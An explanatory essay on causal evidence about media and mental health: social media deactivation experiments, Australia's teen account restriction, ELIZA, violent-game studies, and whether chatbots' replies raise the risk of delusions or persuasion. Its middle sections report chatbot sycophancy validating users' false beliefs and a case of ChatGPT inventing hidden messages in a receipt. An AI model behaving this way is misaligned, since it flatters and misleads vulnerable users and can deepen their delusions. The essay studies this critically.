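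The control group also left, for one week, so that people in both groups agreed to give something up and had their accounts switched off. If the controls had carried on as usual, people in the other group might have reported feeling better because they thought they were supposed to, and disappointed controls might have dropped out. With a one-week control, the groups differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they were paid. The disadvantage is that the experiment measured only the effect of five *extra* weeks. Any lasting benefit from the first week would not show up, because both groups would share it. This is probably a minor problem, because the controls had their accounts back five weeks before the final survey began, and its questions covered only four weeks.

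Some people in the six-week group went back to the platform early. On a typical day, 15–20% of the group used it, compared with about 90% of the controls. Leaving out the people who went back would reintroduce selection bias, because those who can't stay away may differ from those who can. Allcott and colleagues kept them in their assigned group and scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect of staying away completely.

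Leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD. Either improvement would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Allcott and colleagues compare these effects with those of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, which improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average. The improvement from leaving Facebook was about 22% of that, and from leaving Instagram about 15%.

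The Instagram result is statistically significant only before adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Its unadjusted p-value is 0.016, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the experiment had 61 main outcomes, most of them political, and about three would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if leaving Instagram affected none of them. Allcott and colleagues had committed in advance to adjusting for this, and the adjusted p-value is 0.139. They report both because a researcher interested only in emotional state has less reason to adjust for dozens of political outcomes. The unadjusted p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07 SD. A small benefit is therefore the best guess, but it is less certain than the Facebook result, which has an adjusted p-value of 0.002.

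The effects may be larger in some groups than on average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, and no other group of Instagram users showed a clear effect. The benefit of leaving Facebook seemed to be concentrated in people over 35. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, so the findings need to be replicated. People who started out feeling worse did not benefit significantly more than the rest.

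### What people did instead, and who took part

Among participants whose phone use was tracked, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and provides little evidence about the effect of putting the phone down. If those apps have similar effects on mood, the benefit of leaving Instagram would be small even if all of them did harm.

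Participants also knew what they had been assigned to do. Someone who has spent six weeks away from Facebook may expect to feel better and answer accordingly, and the one-week control only partly corrects for this. The extra $125 might also have improved people's mood. Fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study, and everyone who took part had accepted $25 a week to leave Facebook. People who depend on it to see their grandchildren, for example, may well have refused, and leaving might have made them less happy.

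Even so, random assignment made a large difference to the results. Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if there had been no experiment, using methods like those in hundreds of studies of social media. They first compared heavier and lighter users with similar characteristics, then followed changes in the same people over time. Both methods produced estimates that differed unpredictably from the experimental result and sometimes had the opposite sign.

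### Changing only the order of the posts

People who leave Facebook lose its groups, event invitations and friends' photographs as well as the feed. To isolate the effect of the ranking, researchers can change only how the software orders posts. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, part of the same project with Meta. For three months around the 2020 election, they showed a random group of consenting users the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

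Users with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. The change of feed didn't significantly affect how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics. These outcomes are political, so they don't show whether ranking affects loneliness or depression. In a study of mood, any improvement with the newest-first feed could come from seeing different posts or from spending less time on the platform.

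### When one person leaves and the friends stay

The college study estimates the effect of Facebook's arrival at a college, where nearly everyone joined, whereas the deactivation experiment estimates the effect of one person deactivating an account while almost all of their friends stayed.

Suppose a student would score 40 on a scale of distress if nobody at her college used Facebook, and 45 if everybody did, including her. If she alone left, she would stop comparing herself with her classmates' profiles but miss the parties they organised there, and would score 47. A deactivation experiment would compare 47 with 45 and find that Facebook makes her feel slightly better, while a college-wide study would compare 45 with 40 and find that it makes her feel worse. Both findings would be right, and they would differ because of spillovers, the effects of one person's use on other people. Smithsonian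 Magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* describes a similar idea from the statistician Tobias Dahl, who calls it the "cost of missing out".

The real estimates don't show how large these spillovers are. The effect of Facebook's arrival (0.085 SD) is bigger than that of leaving it (0.060 SD), but the first figure comes from American students around 2005, who had far fewer alternatives to Facebook than the adults studied in 2020. Braghieri and colleagues note that their estimate for severe depression, 0.07 SD, is close to the 0.09 SD that an earlier deactivation experiment found for feeling depressed. This similarity would fit an effect that comes mostly from a person's own use, though they warn against reading much into it. Spillovers should be less of a problem in experiments that take AI assistants away from people, because most chatbot conversations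 involve only one person.

### Australia's under-16 restriction

In December 2025, Australia began requiring ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Because the rule covers a whole age group, it could show what happens when friends leave together, but most have not left. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises a working paper based on a survey of 507 Australian teenagers in March and April 2026, in which only about 27% of those aged 14 and 15 were complying. Most of the others said they had stayed because their friends had, or because they feared missing out. On average, teenagers said they would comply if about three quarters of their peers did. Those who had complied reported more boredom and more difficulty keeping up with friends, as one would expect when people leave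 a network that others still use.

In its own survey, *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator eSafety compared children's use just before the restriction with their use three months after it began. The share with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). The fall may be due to the restriction or to other changes over those months.

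*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design, regression discontinuity. The rule applies to a teenager the day before their sixteenth birthday but not the day after. Teenagers just under and just over 16 should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden jump in social media use at that age would be evidence of an effect. The study followed 408 teenagers, but only 87 were close enough to 16 for the main analysis of daily use. It estimated that the rule reduced the share using social media every day by 5 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83, so the result is compatible with almost any effect. Barnes and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect a jump of 45 points, so they would have missed a modest effect.

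The design could also miss some of the restriction's effects. Many of the teenagers just over 16 at the follow-up had been under the restriction until their birthday a few weeks earlier, and may not have gone back to their old habits. They also share classrooms and friends with 15-year-olds. If the restriction changed what a whole school year did, it would affect teenagers both above and below the age cutoff, and comparing them would not show that change.

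The study's simpler figures look more like evidence of an effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. A rough difference-in-differences estimate is that the restriction lowered daily use by about 17 percentage points. But this assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and 16-year-olds may have been increasing their use for other reasons. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms.

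All these estimates concern social media use. There appears to be no sound causal estimate yet of how the restriction affects young people's mental health. There is also no good evidence that children have replaced feeds with chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the regulator's survey found no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, more teenagers reported spending less time with AI companions than reported spending more. Barnes and colleagues planned to survey the same teenagers again in December 2026, and the regulator's evaluation will run for two years.

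## What a chatbot does that a book or a feed does not

The word "interactive" is too broad to explain much, although people who think chatbots are more dangerous than books or feeds usually point to it. *The Paradox of Interactive Media* (Bowman, Ahn and Mercer Kollar, 2020) uses it for any medium whose form or content the user can alter, which includes racing games as well as chatbots. A chatbot combines at least six features that can vary separately: replies that depend on what the user says, the user's control over the topic, memory of the user, agreement with the user, a human-like manner, and constant availability in private.

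Comparing general assistants with companion apps will not separate the effects of memory, personalization and human-like interaction. eSafety's *Talking to machines* (2026) points out that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini now offer all three, just as companion apps do.

### How each part could raise or lower the risk

A woman has begun to suspect that her neighbour is listening to her through the wall. Late one evening she hears clicking and asks a chatbot what it could be.

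If a woman hears clicking and suspects surveillance, a chatbot can respond to that particular clicking, which no thriller about surveillance could do. It might describe listening devices that click, adding a detail to her suspicion. Or it might explain that pipes click as they cool, ask how she has been sleeping and suggest that she see a doctor. The reply depends partly on the chatbot. In a study described in an article from McGill University, researchers simulated delusional conversations with eight language models, and some models protected the user better than others. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that long conversations with a chatbot can amplify delusion-related language. The effect shrank or reversed when the researchers gave the model a score at each turn for how delusional the language was. This study measured wording, which is only an indirect sign of what somebody believes.

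The woman controls the topic, so she can return to the subject of the neighbour every night, whereas a news bulletin moves on to the weather. She can also drop a subject that upsets her, or ask about medication at her own pace. This control makes exposure hard for researchers to measure. Bowman and colleagues describe the same problem with video games, where the amount of violence depends on how each person plays.

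A chatbot with memory can carry a suspicion from one conversation into the next. If it has stored as a fact that her neighbour is listening to her, it may bring up the neighbour when she asks about insomnia. Something similar happens within a single conversation, because the chatbot's earlier messages influence its next reply. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) separated the influences that user and chatbot have on each other, and found that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did most to sustain delusional content. But memory could also help the chatbot remind her that she had the same suspicion in March and that it passed once she had slept. Researchers can vary memory on its own, as one trial has done.

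Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. It comes partly from training, in which people rate a model's replies and developers adjust the model towards those that score well. *Technological folie à deux* argues that raters prefer replies that support what they already believe, so models learn to validate people. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, cite research in which leading models validated users 50% more than humans did.

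Some arithmetic shows how agreement could turn a suspicion into a conviction. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 1% chance that she is right, which means odds of 1 to 99. She assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong, and she treats each agreement as fresh evidence. Each one then doubles the odds:

odds after n agreements = (1/99) × 2ⁿ

After seven agreements the odds are 128 to 99, and she is 56% sure. Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the chatbot is false. If it would have agreed whether or not she was right, its agreement is not evidence, and she should still be only 1% sure. Reading the same book seven times would be less likely to mislead her, because she would know she was reading the same words.

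*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to simulate a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and varies how sycophantic the chatbot is. In the model, sycophancy can lead even this ideal reasoner to become confident in a false belief. A simulation can show that this mechanism is possible, but not how often real people reason this way.

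Some validation is useful because a frightened person who feels believed may keep talking long enough to accept advice. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025), the psychologists Carlbring and Andersson recommend replies that validate the emotion but not the improbable belief.

A chatbot that writes "I understand", perhaps under a human name, may lead a user to treat its answer as another person's judgement. The evidence for this is limited. *Technological folie à deux* cites one study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in belief better than seeing it as conscious did. A human-like manner may also make it easier to mention a worry the user would be ashamed to tell a friend.

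Finally, the chatbot is available at three in the morning, never gets tired, and talks to her in private. A sister would eventually object or fall asleep. But if she has no sister to call, the alternative to the chatbot is to lie awake listening to the clicking. A book on the bedside table is just as private and available, so these features distinguish chatbots from friends more than from books.

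### Pen friends, forums, recommenders and transcripts

Other media and relationships have some of these parts without the rest.

| | Contingent reply | User controls topic | Memory of user | Agreement | Human-like | Always available in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | yes | yes | often | often too much | usually | yes |
| Pen friend | yes, after days | shared | yes | varies | human | no |
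| Online forum | yes, from several people | partly | partly | depends on the forum | human | open all night, often public |
| ELIZA (1966) | yes | yes | a few phrases | very little | to some users | no |
| Video recommender | no | partly | yes | only by showing similar videos | no | yes |
| Somebody else's transcript | no | no | no | with somebody else | on the page only | yes |

Pen friends reply to what a person writes and remember it, yet few people consider letters dangerous, so replies and memory probably don't fully explain any extra harm from chatbots. Letters take days to arrive, which gives the writer time to sleep and talk to other people. A pen friend may also get bored of reading about the same subject.

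The woman could find agreement all night without a chatbot, on a forum for people who believe they are under surveillance. If the forum strengthened her belief just as much, the problem would be agreement on demand, whether from people or software. But a stranger can read the thread on an open forum and disagree.

A video recommender never answers her, but if she watches one video about hidden microphones, it will show her more, and she may take them as a message meant for her. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* cites case reports and observational studies suggesting that algorithmic selection can intensify suspicions in vulnerable people. These studies lack random assignment, so they have the usual selection problems. If they are right, personalization can do harm even when the system never replies.

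Someone who reads another person's transcript is like the student with the printout, and any flattery in the transcript is meant for someone else. If reading did less harm than taking part, the reason could be that the chatbot was not responding to the reader, or that the reader did not care about a stranger's neighbour. A fair comparison therefore needs a transcript on a subject that matters to the reader.

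### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first well-known chatbot, ELIZA, in the 1960s. The program searched each typed sentence for a keyword and applied a rule attached to it (Weizenbaum, 1966). Given "I am very unhappy these days", a rule could keep everything after "I am" and put "How long have you been" in front, without representing what "unhappy" meant. If the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or returned to something the user had said earlier. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes this memory as a queue of statements containing the word "my". A user who had typed "my boyfriend made me come here" could be asked about it many turns later.

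Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can ask a patient to talk about boats without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the question has a purpose, and according to Weizenbaum, this assumption helps maintain the patient's "sense of being heard and understood".

The program's replies expressed sympathy but hardly any opinions. When the user in Weizenbaum's sample conversation remarks that it does not argue, the reply is a question about why the user thinks so. Even so, some people were hard to convince that it was not human. Korducki reports in a History.com article that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that short exposures to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This evidence is anecdotal, and mistakenly believing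 that a program understands you is very different from psychosis.

ELIZA suggests that replying to what people say can make them feel understood, even with hardly any knowledge, memory or flattery. But ELIZA mostly repeated people's own words back to them, so it could not have told the woman how a listening device works. If feeling understood is enough to produce AI-associated delusions (delusional beliefs that developed or worsened alongside chatbot use, whatever the cause), ELIZA could have produced them too. If they require new material that fits the delusion, the risk comes mainly from recent chatbots.

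*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret a machine's replies. Weizenbaum suggested gradually making its performance worse to find when people stopped believing it was human. He also asked what people would come to believe about the program if they knew from the start that it was a machine. These experiments would have varied some parts of interactivity separately, but according to Shrager, Weizenbaum never pursued them. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA in psychological studies, because it kept one side of the conversation constant.

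### The argument and its disputed premise

The case for thinking that chatbots are more dangerous because they answer back can be set out in four steps:

1. Passive media can harm some people.
2. Chatbots give contingent, personalized replies.
3. With the user, the time spent and the subject held equal, such replies raise the risk of harm.
4. So chatbots do harm that passive media would not.

The rise in suicides after news coverage of celebrity suicides supports premise 1, and premise 2 describes how chatbots work. But someone could accept both and still think that a chatbot is no more harmful than a pamphlet containing the same words, so the dispute is about premise 3. The chatbot might even be less harmful, because it may detect signs that the user needs a doctor, which a pamphlet cannot do.

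Each condition in premise 3 excludes another explanation for a difference in harm. Comparing similar users addresses selection, the possibility that the groups already differed. Comparing equal time excludes differences in exposure, such as a night with a chatbot versus ten minutes with a magazine. Matching the subject excludes differences in content, so a conversation about persecution is compared with a book about persecution.

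But these conditions can also hide part of the effect. Suppose that among 1,000 people with suspicions like the woman's, an hour of reading about surveillance leaves 10 more convinced, and an hour with a chatbot also leaves 10 more convinced. Premise 3 is then false. But if readers stop after an hour, the chatbot's replies keep its users talking for four, and each hour convinces another 10 people, the book convinces 10 people and the chatbot 40. The chatbot has then done more harm, even though an hour of each is equally harmful. Holding the subject constant can also hide part of the effect, because a chatbot can discuss this woman's neighbour and no published book does.

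So the conclusion in step 4 could be true even if premise 3 were false. To test premise 3, researchers need to compare people who take part in a conversation with people who only read or watch it. The result may also differ between chatbots, since one that questions delusions could lower the risk while another raises it.

### The amplification spiral

The "amplification spiral" is a detailed proposal for how replies might raise the risk. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) took the name from people who have experienced such episodes. Their review of research on AI-associated delusions, *Characterizing the spiral*, identified three characteristics of chatbots that recurred in reported cases.

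The first is linguistic alignment, in which a chatbot adopts the form of the user's language. In one study they cite, 16 language models completed existing dialogues and adapted to their partner's style, including message length. In another, of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the chatbot adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users adapted their language to the chatbot's more gradually. Between people, such matching builds rapport, and it may make a chatbot seem more trustworthy.

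Augustin and colleagues use the term "hyperpersonalized generation" for content that a chatbot builds from the user's own ideas and history. In one reported case, a man asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. ChatGPT made up these messages, whereas a merely agreeable chatbot could have just told him that the receipt might contain some.

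The remaining characteristic is sycophancy, which here means validating a belief instead of challenging it. Augustin and colleagues suspect it may matter most. They cite preliminary evidence that sycophancy makes people more certain, and other research suggesting that chatbots become more sycophantic when users state their beliefs more confidently. If both findings hold, users who become more certain get more agreement, which makes them more certain still.

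One turn of the spiral might begin when the woman writes that the clicking comes only at night. The chatbot answers in short, anxious sentences like hers, connects the clicking with an argument she had with the neighbour in spring, and praises her for spotting the pattern. That reply shows all three characteristics, which need not occur in a fixed order. In her next message she takes the pattern for granted, and the chatbot builds on it in its next reply.

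The proposal covers two kinds of user. In the "amplifier" role, the chatbot worsens symptoms a person already has. People with psychosis tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence, so fewer turns of the spiral may be enough to worsen their symptoms. In the "catalyst" role, a previously healthy person develops new delusional beliefs, perhaps in the way people come to accept conspiracy theories or a cult's teachings. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that the spiral does not explain why only a minority of users are affected.

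They also state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and they call the spiral "a heuristic for generating testable hypotheses". There is evidence that chatbots have each of the three characteristics, but nobody has shown that the three together produce delusions. Severe cases are the most likely to reach doctors and journalists, and nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively without harm.

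Their definition of AI-associated delusions also assumes something that researchers need to test. It covers persistent false beliefs that the user and the chatbot have actively constructed together, so any case that fits it is one to which the chatbot contributed. The list of three characteristics may be incomplete too. It omits the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages, which was the strongest influence in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. If that finding is right, a less flattering chatbot could still sustain a delusion already in the conversation.

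*Technological folie à deux* reports a simulation of a similar loop. In 300 short conversations, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is evidence that a chatbot can adapt to a paranoid user in unhelpful ways, but it cannot show that the chatbot would make a real person more paranoid, because both sides were language models.

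### Is this another moral panic?

People have had similar fears about many earlier media. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America wrote of radio that "no locks will keep this intruder out". In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment.

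*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) uses these examples to describe a cycle. A new technology becomes popular, and people worry about how it affects the young. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they lack a theory that connects the new technology with earlier ones. Before they can settle the matter, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

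If the cycle Orben describes starts whether or not a medium is harmful, then frightening news stories and studies linking heavy use to distress would probably exist even if chatbots harmed nobody. They are therefore weak evidence of harm. This is a better objection than saying that people are wrong about chatbots because they were wrong about radio.

Critics also saw video games as different from earlier media. In 1976 a psychologist at the National Safety Council condemned *Death Race*, an arcade game in which players ran over stick figures. The psychologist argued that television violence was passive, whereas the player of this game took the first step in creating violence. Bowman and colleagues report that later research found small effects on some forms of aggression from both watched violence and violent games. An American Psychological Association task force did not find that violent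 games were a risk factor for crime. Letting the user take part does not seem to have made the effect of media violence much larger.

Carlbring and Andersson add a clinical version of the objection. People with psychosis have long built the technology of their day into their delusions, including radio and television. Someone who would once have believed that the radio was sending them messages may now believe that ChatGPT is. Chatbots could therefore appear in more delusions without causing additional ones.

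These are good reasons to discount press reports and correlations, but they do not show that a chatbot's replies are harmless. Past false alarms indicate how readily people panic about new media, but they do not measure the effect of replies, because novels, comics and radio dramas did not respond to what a reader or listener said. If chatbots can influence healthy people in the way a cult does, as Augustin and colleagues suggest, then research on how people influence one another may be a better guide than the history of older media.

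Some of the earlier alarms were also justified, as the research on celebrity suicides shows. Others remain unresolved and should not be counted as false. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Orben and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, describe the evidence on social media's causal effects as inconclusive. Observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting or null results.

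Orben's 2020 paper warns that the past is often too different from the future to predict what a new technology will do, and that a harmful one will arrive eventually. Carlbring and Andersson concede that books and films do not converse, and that this difference may change the risk. Orben advises researchers to study the particular use that makes a technology unique, instead of the technology as a whole. For chatbots, that means changing whether or how the chatbot replies while keeping everything else the same.

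## Experiments that compare taking part with looking on

Researchers can't easily change a chatbot's replies while keeping everything else the same, because the replies are most of what the user reads. If one person chats about surveillance for an hour and another reads a magazine article about it, they have read different words, so any difference between them afterwards could come from the words rather than from the chance to reply.

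### The yoked control

Comparing a game with a film can't isolate the effect of taking part, because the two also differ in plot, pace and pictures. Psychologists deal with this problem by using a yoked control, a participant who receives exactly the content another participant produces by interacting, but cannot influence it. Suppose Anna plays a fighting game for 15 minutes while Ben watches her game live on a second screen. Both see the same fight, but only Anna can change what happens. If researchers toss a coin to decide who plays in each of many such pairs, the average difference between players and watchers estimates the effect of taking part.

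Playing still differs from watching in several ways. Anna makes choices, wins and loses, and has to concentrate, while Ben can let his mind wander. She can also play more cautiously when the game upsets her, and Ben then watches that more cautious play whether or not he is upset. A yoked control therefore matches the content, but not how well it suits each person. This matters more with chatbots, because the yoked participant reads answers to somebody else's questions.

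A yoked control also cannot show, on its own, whether taking part makes *violent* content more harmful, because playing any game might stir people up. Testing that takes four groups. Suppose average aggression scores are 12 after playing a violent game, 9 after watching it, 11 after playing a calm game and 8 after watching that:

(12 − 9) − (11 − 8) = 0

In this example, playing adds 3 points, and violence adds 1 point for both players and watchers. The usual fear about violent games is that violence adds more for players than for watchers, which would make the result of this subtraction greater than zero.

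### Violent games, played and watched

Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken (2008) used three of these four groups in *Experimental Study of the Differential Effects of Playing Versus Watching Violent Video Games*. Dutch schoolchildren aged 10 to 13 drew numbered slips of paper to decide their group. One child played Tekken 3, a fighting game, for 15 minutes. A second watched the same game on another television behind a partition, and a third played Crash Bandicoot 2, a non-violent game, in a separate room. The children then joined their classmates for free play. At the end of the day, the participants named children who had hit, teased, frightened or gossiped about someone. They also said whether each act was a joke or deliberately hostile, and the researchers counted only the hostile acts.

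The analysis covered 56 children. Boys who had played the violent game were more aggressive than boys who had watched it (p = 0.01), while the girls' groups did not differ. However, boys who played the violent game were not significantly more aggressive than boys who played the non-violent game, Crash Bandicoot (p = 0.16). Boys who only watched the violent game were, if anything, less aggressive than boys who played the non-violent one. One would expect this pattern if playing any game makes boys rowdier, or if watching another child play calms or bores them. A group that watched the non-violent game could have helped to separate these explanations, and Polman and colleagues say it would have been informative.

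Only 8 boys played the violent game, and 10 watched it. With groups that small, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.4 SD, which would be enormous for 15 minutes of play. Because only a very large estimate can reach significance in such a small sample, any estimate that does is likely to be too high. Polman and colleagues instead take the significant result in so few children as a sign that the effect is strong. In addition, about a third of the children had guessed what the study was about.

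Polman and colleagues cite three earlier studies, two from 1987 and one from 2003, that found no difference between playing and watching. They object that these studies did not ask other children about real aggressive acts, and that one compared a game with a television programme that differed in pace and excitement. These criticisms are fair, but one of the 1987 studies, by Graybill and colleagues, did include all four combinations of playing or observing a violent or non-violent game.

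A larger experiment suggests that playing has more effect than watching. Lin, in *Do video games exert stronger effects on aggression than film?* (2012), randomly assigned 102 male college students to play a violent game, watch recorded play or watch comparable film scenes. The players had larger increases in aggressive feelings, aggressive thoughts and physical arousal. How strongly they identified with the character did not explain the difference. But no group played a calm game, and any fast game can raise a player's heart rate. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions, and a student who feels more aggressive for a few minutes may not treat anyone differently.

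*Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* (Ubaradka and Khanganba, 2025) looked at long-term habits instead. It compared 27 students who played violent games for at least two hours a day with 27 who watched violent films and television for as long but did not play games. The study tested how well they recognised emotions in faces, because one theory of media violence predicts that heavy users become worse at recognising happy ones. It found no such bias. This is weak evidence about interactivity because the students had chosen their own habits, and people who prefer games to films may differ in other ways. With 27 people in each group, a simple comparison would also miss most differences smaller than about three quarters of a standard deviation.

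These studies make it plausible that players are briefly more stirred up than watchers. They do not establish that playing a violent game is more harmful than watching one, and none of them measured serious violence.

### The Supreme Court on interactivity

In 2005 California banned the sale and rental of violent video games to anyone under 18. When the games industry sued, the state argued that games were a special problem because the player takes part in the violence and determines its outcome. In June 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two. Justia's *Brown, et al. v. Entertainment Merchants Assn. et al* (2011) reproduces the opinions.

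Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a majority of five that letting the audience determine the outcome was nothing new, since readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had done so since at least 1969. Taking part in the violence seemed to the majority "more a matter of degree than of kind". Scalia quoted Judge Richard Posner, who had written that all good literature is interactive because it draws readers in and makes them quarrel with the characters.

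Posner's sense of "interactive" differs from the one that matters for chatbots, which is the ability to give a contingent reply, one that depends on what the user says. A reader may argue with Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, but arguing won't change what he does on the next page. A choose-your-own-adventure book comes closer, but it can't give a contingent reply either, because its author wrote every branch before the reader opened it.

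Scalia, writing for the majority, noted that California relied mainly on the psychologist Craig Anderson, who had testified in a similar case that violent games and violent television had effects of "about the same" size. If that is right, playing does little more harm than watching. Scalia also objected that nearly all the research was correlational and that the measured effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after a violent game.

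Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because its definition of a violent game was too vague. He thought the majority had dismissed interactivity too quickly. He compared reading about Raskolnikov's axe murder with playing a game in which the player controls a character with his own face, decides whether to kill, swings the axe and hears the victim cry out. Alito wrote that these would be different experiences for most people, and concluded that the effects on at least some minors might also differ.

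Alito's example shows that the experiences differ, which the majority accepted in a footnote. Experiments are needed to test whether their *effects* differ too, and Alito did not claim to know. The majority did not find that interactivity is harmless. Under American free-speech law, California had to prove its case, so uncertain evidence counted against the state. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell (2012), in *Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court*, suggest that the majority may have set the standard of proof too high. They also advise researchers to drop studies with little relevance outside the laboratory.

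### Conversation against static text

A fighting game responds to a player's button presses but not to the player's beliefs. Research on persuasion by AI is more relevant to concerns about chatbots, because some experiments have compared conversations to written messages on the same subject.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Some then talked with a language model that was trying to persuade them, while others read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Everyone then rated the position again. Conversation moved people further than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These percentages imply that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly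 two thirds as far as conversation did.

Two smaller experiments found no clear advantage for interaction. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) compared a single generic message with several alternatives, including conversations with an AI. All of them changed attitudes, but there was no evidence that interaction was much more persuasive than the generic message. The conversations were six turns long, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research.

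Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, ran their experiment in Hebrew on the messaging app Telegram. Participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions. They then either chatted with a partner or read the partner's written paragraphs, and answered the questions again. The partner was a person for half of them and a bot for the rest. People changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs.

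Havin and Kleinman's experiment can't rule out an advantage of 41%, like the one for GPT-4o, so its result contradicts that finding less than it seems to. Each group had 50 people and therefore 250 answers. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +8 percentage points, and an advantage of 41% would be about 7.5 points here. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the true interval is wider. Some people also change their answers for no particular reason, which makes a real difference between groups harder to detect.

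| Experiment | Outcome | After conversation | After static text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | Shift in agreement, 0–100 scale | about 10 points | about 7 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4.5 | Same | about 10.5 points | about 7 points |
| Havin and Kleinman | Answers changed | 19.2% | 18.4% |

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had far more participants, 76,977 in all, so the best estimate is that conversation is more persuasive than a short message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But neither comparison shows that the replies caused the difference, because the conversations also contained more material.

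### Length, time or information?

The conversations in the 2025 experiments lasted 9 minutes and 7 turns on average, while most adults can read the 200-word message used for comparison in about a minute. People who talked to the model therefore spent more time on the subject and probably saw more arguments, so a 2,000-word essay might have persuaded them just as well.

Information seems to contribute a lot to persuasion. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Personalization contributed much less. Giving the model details about the person, such as their existing opinion and reasons for it, added 0.43 points on average.

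In a later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of information in live conversations by making some chatbots write as briefly and slowly as elite human debaters. Their messages shrank from 294 words to 55, and each took about 92 seconds to arrive instead of less than one. The number of turns barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4, but checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. These chatbots became 4.2 points less persuasive and lost their advantage over coached debaters.

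This result makes time spent an unlikely explanation, because participants with the slow chatbot spent about ten minutes waiting for replies and were still persuaded less. It also shows that replying is not enough to produce the full effect, since both chatbots replied equally often. However, people also felt less understood by the slow chatbot, so the experiment changed more than information.

Information may explain all or only part of the gap between conversation and text, depending on how one extrapolates. If each claim adds 0.30 points, a conversation would need 10 to 12 more claims than the message to produce a gap of 2.94 to 3.60 points. The average conversation in the 2025 experiments contained only 5.6 claims, although the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have been higher. On this estimate, information explains only part of the gap. But the 2026 results fit a curve on which each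 doubling of claims adds the same amount. If the drop from 37 claims to 12 accounts for all of the 4.2 points, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. Information would then explain the whole gap if the conversation contained two to three times as many claims as the message.

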